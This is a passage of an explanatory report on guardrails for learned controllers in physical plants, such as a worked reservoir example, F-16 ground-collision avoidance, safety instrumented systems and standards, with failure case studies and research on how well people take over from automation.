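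The second system was a small rover that used a laser scanner to drive along a corridor. As the rover neared an obstacle, the guardrail capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. The researchers checked the distances at which the guardrail acted on obstacles ahead by commanding the rover to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guardrail triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The guardrail slowed the rover where it came too close to the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

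The distances to the side walls were less conservative because the corridor was only about 2 m wide, and larger distances would have caused many needless stops. The researchers argued that smaller distances were enough because the network's design limits its commands to 1 m/s. This part of the protection therefore relied on a speed limit inside the untrusted network, and the simulated attack removed that limit.

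These tests show that the switching works on real machines at high speed. They were a few demonstrations with known faults, so they don't measure how often the switching would fail. Three of the seven researchers hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

### Correcting commands with a barrier function

Switching to the fallback is abrupt. At the reservoir, it would triple the flow in the river below the dam. A command filter is gentler because it changes the learned controller's command only as much as safety requires.

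Many such filters use a control barrier function. This is a formula $h$ that is positive inside the safety envelope, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The plant may move towards the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. If $h$ starts positive and the inequality always holds, $h$ can never become negative.

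For the reservoir, let $h$ be the room that would be left below 100 m after the worst-case flood if the gates started to open now. At normal release, with the whole flood still to come, $h$ is 97.48 m minus the current level. During the flood, a full release of 300 m³/s keeps $h$ constant, and every m³/s less than that uses up 0.18 cm of room per hour. If $r$ is the commanded release, then

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = 0.0018\,(r-300),$$

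and the inequality becomes

$$r \ge 300 - \frac{\alpha h}{0.0018}.$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.5 per hour, the lowest release that the filter allows as the flood begins is:

| Water level | Room left, $h$ | Lowest allowed release |
|---|---|---|
| 96.76 m | 0.72 m | 100 m³/s |
| 96.94 m | 0.54 m | 150 m³/s |
| 97.12 m | 0.36 m | 200 m³/s |
| 97.30 m | 0.18 m | 250 m³/s |
| 97.48 m | 0 | 300 m³/s |

If the learned controller commands 100 m³/s at 97.12 m, the filter raises the command to 200 m³/s, but it would leave a command of 250 m³/s unchanged. The river downstream rises in stages, but the dam starts to release extra water at a level 72 cm lower than it would under the simple trip rule. With a larger $\alpha$, the filter starts to act at a higher level. At 2 per hour, it starts at 97.30 m and behaves much more like a switch.

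The hard part is choosing a suitable $h$. A barrier function is valid only if the actuators can satisfy the inequality everywhere inside the envelope. The obvious choice, the distance to the limit (100 m minus the level), fails this test. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and an inflow of 500 m³/s, the filter would require a release of 361 m³/s at 99.5 m, but the dam can release only 300 m³/s. The first formula passes because it accounts for the capacity of the gates, the hour they need to open and the length of the flood.

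### Allowing a command only if a safe path remains

It can be very difficult to find a valid barrier function for a plant with dozens of interacting parts. A predictive safety filter avoids this by searching for an escape route every time the controller proposes a command:

1. Predict where the plant would be after one step with the proposed command, in the worst conditions.
2. Search for a backup plan, meaning a sequence of commands that would keep the plant within its limits from there and leave it in a state known to be safe.
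3. If there is one, carry out the proposed command and store the plan.
4. If there isn't, carry out the next command of the plan stored at the previous step.

The last step is safe because the stored plan already allowed for the worst conditions. If the filter had a valid plan at the start, it can always follow the stored plan when it can't find a new one.

Suppose the reservoir's filter runs every hour, the water is at 97.00 m and the controller commands the gates to keep the normal release. In the worst case, the water would reach 97.72 m after an hour. If the gates then started to open, it would rise another 2.16 m and peak at 99.88 m, so the filter allows the command. At 97.20 m, the same calculation gives a peak of 100.08 m, so the filter opens the gates immediately, which limits the peak to 99.72 m.

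This is similar to the model predictive control described earlier, except that the filter assumes the worst-case inflow instead of using the LSTM's inflow forecast to predict the water level. Unlike a fixed trip level, the filter can also account for gates that are already half open or a second outlet, but it needs a reliable model of the plant and enough computing time to find a plan before the next step.

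### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is the best-known guardrail that works by checking its escape route. It takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who may be unconscious from high acceleration or may not know which way is up. Sha also treats people as components whose behaviour nobody can verify. One of his examples is a pump that gives a hospital patient more morphine at the press of a button and must be safe whatever the patient does.

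The system described in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery, including a short delay, a roll to wings-level, a 5 g pull-up and a climb. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust. The system also scans a stored digital map of the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance. It starts the recovery at the last moment when the manoeuvre would still clear the ground.

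The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their aims. The first was to do no harm, so the system manoeuvres only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. The second was not to impede the pilot's mission. This order makes sense because pilots can switch off a system that endangers or impedes them, and it can't save them once it is off.

To meet the second aim, the developers had to find out when a recovery would annoy a pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the flight tests. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions, pulled up when they reached their comfort threshold and rated their anxiety at that moment. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. An automatic recovery has to begin late enough that pilots don't consider it a nuisance,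 but early enough that the aircraft still clears the ground. The interval between these two limits is called the nuisance budget.

The developers measured this interval in time because the same height above the ground can be safe in level flight and fatal in a steep dive. In the tests that Skoog describes, pilots began with an interval of at least four seconds and reduced it to no less than 1.5 seconds. The reservoir's limit is also, in effect, a limit on time. The dam needs 2.52 m of room to get through six hours of flood, and a smaller lake would need a much larger margin.

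Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the main reason they trusted the system was its lack of false alarms. The pilots' trust was also helped by having trained to fly the same manoeuvre themselves, and by two arrows on the display that moved together as a recovery approached. The researchers worried that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than before, which would reduce the protection. The pilots were evaluators with long experience of the system, so their opinions may differ from those of ordinary squadron pilots.

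Earlier systems only warned the pilot. They prevented too few crashes, partly because an unconscious pilot can't respond and a disoriented one may pull the wrong way.

By 2009, a research F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in test flights over 22 years. The system, Auto GCAS, entered service in 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that it has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) quotes the same figures from the head of the company's Israeli division and reports that Israel is about to install the system. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL), counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. It estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a working F-16 flies into the ground, the cause of 75 percent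 of F-16 fatalities.

A count of saves doesn't show how often the system failed or intervened needlessly, and two of these sources have an interest in selling the system. Still, the saves are unusually good evidence that a safety device works. In one of them, a student pilot had passed out and the aircraft was diving at the ground, so it would almost certainly have crashed without the system. The US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

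### Needless interventions in a light aircraft

A similar system for small private aircraft shows how much work the second aim takes. NASA developed the system, and *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) tested it for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, in more than 60,000 simulated situations with a Cessna 172, a common four-seater. The system prevented a collision in 98.45 percent of the situations in which it had to protect the aircraft. Many of the failures happened near the aircraft's stall speed in very mountainous terrain.

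They then fed the system data from more than 8,000 real flights near Los Angeles. It would have taken control needlessly at least once in 34.05 percent of them, mostly near airports, where aircraft descend towards the ground to land. Some flights were practice landings in which the aircraft touched down and took off again, or rehearsals of emergency landings.

The flight data included only position, altitude and speed, so the researchers had to estimate the aircraft's angles, and some of the false activations came from errors in the data. Even so, Hook and colleagues conclude that the system needs more tuning. In their simulations, most recoveries began with plenty of room left, which suggests that the system could start them later.

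The system's predictions were also less accurate for recoveries that turned left. When it used a climbing left turn, it prevented 96.6 percent of collisions, compared with 98.8 percent for a right turn. A guardrail that predicts an escape path depends on an accurate model of the aircraft, even when that model contains no machine learning.

### Safety instrumented systems

Chemical plants and refineries have used separate guardrails for decades. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic unit and final elements, such as shut-off valves. It normally does nothing, but if the pressure in a reactor passes a set value, it closes the feed valve, whatever the main control system is doing. At the reservoir, the equivalent would be a second level gauge, a small logic unit with one rule and a separate drive for the gates, none of which a software update to the forecaster could change.

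The international standard for such systems, IEC 61511, rates them by how likely they are to fail when needed. For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, the safety integrity levels (SILs) are:

| Level | Average chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
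| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The most worrying failures are hidden ones, such as a gate drive that has rusted solid. Nobody notices until the system has to act or someone tests it. If hidden failures occur $\lambda$ times a year on average and engineers test the system every $T$ years, an undetected failure has existed for half the test interval on average. The chance that the system is broken when needed is then roughly

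$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

Suppose the reservoir's safety system has a hidden failure once every 50 years on average, and engineers test it every year. The average chance that it won't work when needed is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, or 1 in 100, on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. A second complete system in parallel would reduce this to about 1 in 7,500 if the two always failed independently. If 5 percent of failures disable both at once, for example because ice jams both drives, the chance is about 1 in 1,600, and most of it comes from these shared failures.

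This rating doesn't depend on the accuracy of the LSTM, but the safety of the dam does, because better forecasts bring the water to the trip level less often. The expected number of failures a year is the number of times a year the pair of systems has to act, multiplied by its chance of failing each time. If poor forecasts bring the water to the trip level once in ten years, the pair would fail to act about once in 16,000 years. If they do so every year, the pair would fail about once in 1,600 years.

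The figures cover equipment failures but don't show whether 97.48 m was the right value. IEC 61511 deals with errors such as a wrongly chosen value through rules for how people specify, check and change the system.

### Limits around Google's data-centre cooling

One of the first large learned controllers with published safeguards ran the cooling in Google's data centres. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began in 2016 with a system that advised human operators, and in 2018 announced one that set the equipment directly. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system then chose the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that met its safety constraints.

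DeepMind's software discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits written by the data-centre operators. The local control system then checked them against its own limits before carrying them out. If the learned system broke a limit or lost its connection, the plant returned to conventional rules. Operators could also switch the learned system off at any time. The engineers gave up some savings by keeping the allowed range narrower than the equipment could handle.

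Average energy savings rose from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent after roughly nine months. In 2022, DeepMind reported tests of a related system in two commercial buildings, where it used 9 and 13 percent less energy than the conventional controls. These savings show that a controller can be useful within tight limits, but they are weak evidence of how well the limits would have held in an emergency. An overheated server room would also do much less harm than an overtopped dam.

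The confidence check is also the weakest layer because the networks can all produce similar wrong forecasts. The two sets of written limits don't have this problem.

### What the standards require

ASTM F3269 is the main standard for run-time assurance in aircraft. Its first edition, in 2017, covered drones, and the 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. It allows an aircraft to use a complex function that nobody can fully verify, provided that a safety monitor watches the aircraft, a switch can disconnect the function and at least one recovery function can take over. Developers must build these protective parts, but not the complex function, as rigorously as the hazard requires. Hook and colleagues use this architecture to explain the ground-collision system for light aircraft.

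IEC 61511 covers the whole life of a safety instrumented system. The plant's owner must first identify the hazards and decide how much risk each layer of protection has to remove. A written specification then states the trip point, the safe state and how fast the system must respond. Engineers must show by calculation that the design reaches the required integrity level, test it at set intervals and assess the effects of any change before making it. The safety system must also be independent enough of the main control system that one fault can't disable both.

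Under the second edition, from 2016, an owner may claim that the ordinary control system reduces the risk by at most a factor of 10, unless that system meets the standard's requirements for safety systems. A learned forecaster would normally belong to the ordinary control system, so even an excellent accuracy record would not allow the owner to leave out the separate trip.

Neither standard explains how to approve a learned model as part of the guardrail. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based, advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect safety and describes ways to supervise a learned component with conventional ones, such as a monitor with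 a fallback. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a plant against it. The two bodies have worked on a technical specification, TS 22440, to turn the guidance into requirements.

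## What must be true for a fixed limit to work?

A fixed limit protects a plant only if several assumptions are true. The sensors must be right, the limit must be designed for a severe enough worst case, and the actuators must respond in time. A safe state must exist, and the fallback controller must be able to reach it from any point where it takes over. No single fault may affect both the guardrail and the system it guards. If one of these assumptions is false, a rule can run exactly as written and still cause an accident, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. A more cautious limit leaves more room for error, but it also intervenes more often when nothing is wrong, and staff may then weaken it.

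### The sensors are right

In December 2005, pumps overfilled a hilltop reservoir at the Taum Sauk power station in Missouri. Water poured over the wall and washed away about 200 m of the dam, and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) describes how the pipe holding the pressure sensors that measured the water level had come loose and bowed sideways, which lifted the sensors. With less water above them, they showed a level about 1.2 m too low. The control software would have stopped the last pump if the reading had been only 9 cm higher.

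If the gauge at the invented reservoir read 1.2 m too low, the guardrail would act at a true level of 98.68 m instead of 97.48 m. The worst-case flood would then peak at 101.20 m.

The usual remedy is to install three sensors and use the middle reading, so one faulty sensor can't determine the result. The rate-of-change check described earlier can also help. With both pumps running, the water at Taum Sauk normally rose 30 cm in seven or eight minutes. About six hours before the breach, the readings took 20 minutes to rise that far. The software recorded this but had no alarm for it.

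### The worst case is large enough

The trip level of 97.48 m at the invented reservoir allows for a flood of 500 m³/s lasting six hours. Suppose a six-hour flood of 600 m³/s arrives instead, just as the water reaches that level.

| | Flood of 500 m³/s | Flood of 600 m³/s |
|---|---|---|
| Rise while the gates open (one hour) | 0.72 m | 0.90 m |
| Rise over the next five hours | 1.80 m | 2.70 m |
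| Total rise | 2.52 m | 3.60 m |
| Peak level | 100.00 m | 101.08 m |
| Trip level that would have been low enough | 97.48 m | 96.40 m |

The guardrail opens the gates at the right moment, but the water still passes 100 m four hours later. The error is in the number 500. The code meets its specification, so no test of it would reveal a fault.

A flood 20 percent larger needs a margin 43 percent larger because the dam can't release any more water than before. With the gates fully open, the surplus of inflow over release grows by half, from 200 to 300 m³/s. A flood of 500 m³/s that lasted nine hours instead of six would also raise the water to a peak of 101.08 m.

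Engineers can plan for a larger flood, but that would mean a trip level of 96.40 m, which would keep another 2.2 million m³ of storage empty. They can also build an emergency spillway that releases water without any command. Either way, someone has to estimate the largest plausible flood, often from the same short record used to train the forecaster. They can at least apply physical reasoning and add a safety factor.

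The worst case can also change after engineers have set the limit. The wall at Taum Sauk had sunk by 30 to 60 cm since it was built. In September 2005, operators filled the reservoir to within about 12 cm of the top of the wall's lowest section, and winds from the remains of Hurricane Rita drove waves over it.

### The actuators respond in time

Suppose a gate at the invented reservoir jams and the dam can release only 200 m³/s instead of 300. The planned flood of 500 m³/s would then raise the water by 3.42 m after the trip, to 100.90 m. Engineers usually allow for this by calculating the limit with the largest gate out of service and opening the gates regularly to check that they still move.

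A command can also fail to reach the machinery. After the Taum Sauk breach, the owner, AmerenUE, found a misspelled signal name in the program for one of the two pumping units, so the emergency probes could never have stopped that unit. The mistake made no difference that day because the unit had already shut down, but nobody had noticed it before the breach. Wetting a probe and checking whether each pump stopped would have exposed it.

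### The fallback can reach a safe state

Stopping the pumps at Taum Sauk would have been safe because the pumps filled the reservoir. Other systems have no equivalent safe response. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and robotaxis that stopped in the road have blocked other traffic. At the invented dam, full release is safe only if the river below can carry 300 m³/s. If flows above 250 m³/s would flood a village, the guardrail would protect the dam but flood the village. One solution is to cap the release at 250 m³/s and start it earlier, at 97.03 m.

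Even when a safe state exists, the fallback may take over too late to reach it. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) gives the example of a drone that checks only whether its next step is clear. As the drone flies straight at a tree, every step passes the check until it is too close to turn. The recoverability check described earlier would prevent this.

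The invented reservoir's trip rule can also intervene too late. The rule is based on the dam releasing 100 m³/s when the guardrail acts. If the learned controller had shut the gates completely to save water, the level would rise 90 cm in the first hour instead of 72 cm, and the planned flood would peak at 100.18 m. The envelope must therefore include a minimum release of 100 m³/s when the water is near the trip level, as well as a limit on the water level.

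### No shared faults

Taum Sauk's level measurement originally used three pressure sensors. Staff removed one from the calculation because its readings differed from the others. All three were in the same pipe, so when the pipe moved, the remaining two rose together and their readings still matched.

One fault can affect both a learned controller and its guardrail if they share a level gauge, computer or power supply, or if the guardrail uses the LSTM's inflow forecast to decide when to open the gates. The remedy is to give the guardrail separate equipment, as in safety instrumented systems, preferably with sensors of a different kind and in a different place.

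### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle, known as the angle of attack. Boeing added a hard-coded function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. It contained no machine learning. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency, describes how it worked:

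1. MCAS could act when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.
2. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel.
4. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

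The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020).

On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20° higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, but only partly at the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

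On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight read 59° higher than the right. The crew apparently used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor. But the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had left it, so they had to keep pulling back to hold the aircraft level. Judging by the flight data, they later reconnected the motor. Five seconds after their last short correction, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

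MCAS applied its rule consistently in both crashes, which made things worse because a persistent false reading kept triggering the same wrong command. Simply comparing the two sensors would have revealed the fault. The comparison could not have shown which sensor was wrong, but MCAS could have switched off when they disagreed.

Boeing relied on one sensor partly because of an assumption about pilots. Its safety analysis rated an unintended MCAS command as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This rating assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, correct it immediately without exceptional skill and follow a memorised procedure. Boeing also assumed, following official guidance, that they would react within three seconds. A more severe rating would have required greater reliability, which generally means a second sensor.

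Boeing checked the rating in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In the real flights, that reading also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the two pilots' displays disagreed on airspeed and altitude. So the fault that triggered MCAS also made it harder for the pilots, who were the fallback, to see what was wrong.

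The day before, a different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution, and the House committee credits the recognition of the problem to a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Recovery was possible, but a safety analysis must be based on what ordinary crews will do reliably.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could set off before assuming a correct response. Its findings were preliminary. Investigators did not fully agree about the Ethiopian crash, and NTSB (2022) published its own comments on that investigation after Ethiopia's final report left them out. The House report, by the committee's Democratic staff, also blames Boeing's management and weak oversight by the aviation regulator, the FAA.

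### The cost of caution

A guardrail designed for the worst case will often act when it doesn't need to. Suppose the invented reservoir is at 97.48 m and a small flood of 200 m³/s lasts three hours. At normal release, the water would peak at 98.02 m, well within the limit. The guardrail opens the gates anyway, because a level gauge can't show how large the flood will become.

The guardrail may then switch back and forth. With an inflow of 200 m³/s, the water rises 18 cm an hour at normal release and falls 18 cm an hour at full release. If the guardrail returned control as soon as the level dropped below 97.48 m, the gates would soon have to open again, sending repeated surges down the river. Waiting until the level reaches 97.12 m gives at least two hours between switches, but wastes more water.

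The ground-collision system for light aircraft described earlier would have taken control needlessly in about a third of real flights. If a guardrail keeps intervening like this, people will want to change it.

They did so at Taum Sauk. Besides the pressure sensors, the reservoir had two emergency probes that were meant to stop the pumps when water touched them. Staff raised the probes to "avoid spurious trips". This table compares their heights with the lowest point of the wall, which surveyors measured after the breach:

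| Date | Lower probe | Upper probe |
|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | 30 cm below the wall's lowest point | 24 cm below |
| December 2004 | 9 cm below | 3 cm below |
| September 2005 until the breach | 12 cm above | 20 cm above |

The probes ended up so high that water would flow over the wall before reaching them. According to FERC (2020), an independent panel listed this among the main causes of the breach.

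Staff had also weakened the software by adding a 60-second delay and requiring both probes to be wet instead of either one. The delay was meant to keep waves from stopping the pumps, but a wave would probably touch a probe for only a few seconds. With both pumps running, the water rose about 4 cm in 60 seconds. On the day of the breach, the water reached the lower probe but didn't trigger the emergency stop. FERC estimates that with the original rule and a ten-second delay, the lower probe would have stopped the pumps and kept at least 9 cm of water from going over the wall. Some water would still have overflowed because the probe was too high.

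Staff did make one safer change after they found the loose pipe in October 2005. They lowered the normal stopping level by about 60 cm, but put off the repair until the following spring. The superintendent told police that people above and below him then wanted to know why the plant was producing less electricity, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*.

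A better response to needless trips is to fix their cause, for example with a delay just long enough to ignore waves. Taum Sauk had no formal process for reviewing or testing such changes. The person who changed the software decided how much to test it.

### Learned envelopes

A learned envelope uses data to estimate which states are safe, so it can be less cautious when conditions allow. Suppose a model at the invented reservoir predicts that no flood in a dry month will exceed 300 m³/s. The dam can release that much, so the water would rise only 36 cm while the gates opened. The trip level could therefore be 99.64 m, which would free 4.3 million m³ of storage, as much as the dam normally releases in 12 hours. But if the model were wrong and a flood of 500 m³/s came, the water would peak at 102.16 m.

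Learned envelopes are also useful when nobody can write a formula for the danger, such as one that predicts when a tower of blocks is about to fall. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained filters for a simulated robot arm that pulls the middle block from a stack of three. The filters use a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how each action will change that list. If the model predicts that the robot is heading for an unavoidable failure, a fallback takes over.

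Such a model can be overconfident about unfamiliar situations. In a simpler test, the training data didn't include a car entering a certain obstacle. When the model simulated this, it predicted that the car would suddenly reappear somewhere safe. Seo and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble and treated a prediction as a failure if the members disagreed too much about it. The last row of the table shows a version that also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty.

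| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Learned, ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Learned, avoids unfamiliar predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Learned, avoids all uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The third filter halved the failures but overrode more than a third of the actions. The most cautious filter reduced failures slightly further, but the robot completed fewer tasks with it than with no filter. Seo and colleagues note that their method doesn't guarantee safety.

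How much caution hinders a system depends partly on what its safety filter can detect. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, compared three learned filters on the task of steering a simulated ball through a maze with a block in it. Only the camera images showed the block. The first filter used the planner's world model, the second used a world model also trained on examples of danger, and the third used a separate network trained only on those examples. They set each filter to accept about 2 percent of dangerous actions.

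| Filter | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions accepted when the block was the danger | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% |
| Planner's world model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety training | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner's world model had discarded the block's position. The model's filter met the overall target of 2 percent, but missed far more of the dangers that the block caused and refused many safe actions elsewhere. With the separate network as its filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and collisions fell from 48 to 7 percent of runs. But reducing the share of dangerous actions that the network accepted from 2 to 0.2 percent raised the share of safe actions it refused from 16 to 28 percent. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model.

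*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) reports a related problem in experiments on real hardware. Some models could not predict a failure and could detect it only after it had happened, when it was too late for a guardrail to prevent it.

Another approach is to keep the plant close to conditions in the training data. Kang describes an envelope that excludes both unfamiliar states and states from which the plant would inevitably drift into them. A simulated hopping robot fell over when the envelope was set too loosely and stood still when it was set too strictly. But the envelope is also learned from data, so its estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

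*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes making a filter more cautious as its model's recent errors grow. Like the adaptive margin described earlier, this approach could react too slowly to a sudden flood. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) warns that a filter's corrections may also push a robot into unfamiliar states that its main controller can't handle.

For a dam, the safest use of a learned envelope is to let it lower the fixed trip level but never raise it. If the learned model detected signs of a 600 m³/s flood, it could lower the trip level from 97.48 m to 96.40 m in time. If it failed to detect them, the fixed rule would still apply. This arrangement leaves the extra 4.3 million m³ of storage unused in dry months, because using it would mean relying on the learned model for the dam's safety.

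## How well do people take over when the automation asks?

People usually respond quickly when automation prompts them to act, but often badly. In driving experiments, people took less than three seconds on average to resume control. Over Europe, pilots correctly followed at most a third of the automatic warnings to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Takeovers tend to go worse when the warning comes late or the person has stopped paying attention. Training and earlier warnings help. Very little of this evidence comes from systems with learned forecasters, so applying it to them takes some judgement.

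### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator watches the automation and takes over when it fails. The operator gets the hardest cases but has had little practice, because the automation handles everything else.

Manual skill fades first when operators don't use it. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. When something goes wrong and an expert who has spent years watching a screen has to take over, they may control the process like a beginner.

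Operators also need time to build an up-to-date picture of the plant, and someone who has to act at once doesn't have that time. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it for them. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

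Suppose the water in the invented reservoir reaches the trip level once in ten years, and the guardrail calls an operator each time. Five crews share the shifts, so each crew would get an average of 0.6 calls in a 30-year career, and more than half would never get one. If it takes 15 minutes to reach the operator and the operator needs another 30 to understand the situation, the margin below 100 m has to grow from 2.52 to 2.79 m.

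Bainbridge's paper is mostly an argument, but later studies support parts of it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced. Their handling of the aircraft was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. For a dam operator, whose job is nearly all judgement, losing mental skills is more worrying than losing manual ones.

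In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs of the same problem with a learned system, although it recognised images and made no forecasts. They studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced software that highlights possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, the doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

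### Complacency, automation bias and loss of situation awareness

Automation complacency means checking automation too little, usually because it has worked well for a long time. For example, a dam operator might stop comparing the LSTM's forecasts with the river gauge after two years without a large error. Complacency tends to grow as automation improves, because people are worse at noticing failures in a system that rarely fails.

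*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the findings on partly automated cars as mixed. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on. Findings also differ on whether the automation changes how hard drivers have to think.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the automation raised no alarm. To measure it, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans in *Automation Bias in Mammography* and showed them grades that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Even very experienced radiologists graded only 46 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 percent when it was right. Accuracy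 fell further among inexperienced radiologists, from 80 to 20 percent.

Loss of situation awareness means no longer knowing what state the system is in. A pilot who has let the autopilot control the altitude may not know how high the aircraft is when the autopilot disconnects. Even someone who distrusts the automation and would gladly overrule it can lack the information to do so.

### How fast drivers take over

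The largest body of evidence on takeover comes from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Nearly all used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. The car drove itself until it requested a takeover or something dangerous appeared, and researchers timed how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button. The events were staged, so the results don't depend on how a learned forecaster fails.

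The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The table shows how particular conditions changed the average in studies that compared them directly.

| Condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the danger | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
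| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| A takeover the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible request instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for handheld devices and repeated takeovers are more reliable than those for closed eyes, anticipation and audible requests, which each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers who had already done one takeover responded a full second faster, which suggests that laboratory averages underestimate how long drivers will need for their first takeover on a real road.

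The first row shows that drivers with more time responded more slowly. This is probably a good sign, because a driver with 20 seconds, unlike one with four, can look around before taking the wheel. In one study, the car gave a 60-second countdown, and drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise found that longer warnings led to slower but better takeovers, and described less than seven seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver.

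Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. In the countdown study, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, so a driver one standard deviation slower than average needed 29 seconds. Across the studies, groups with slower averages also had much wider spreads. Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the same team, point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions come from the outliers, and stress that the meta-analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well.

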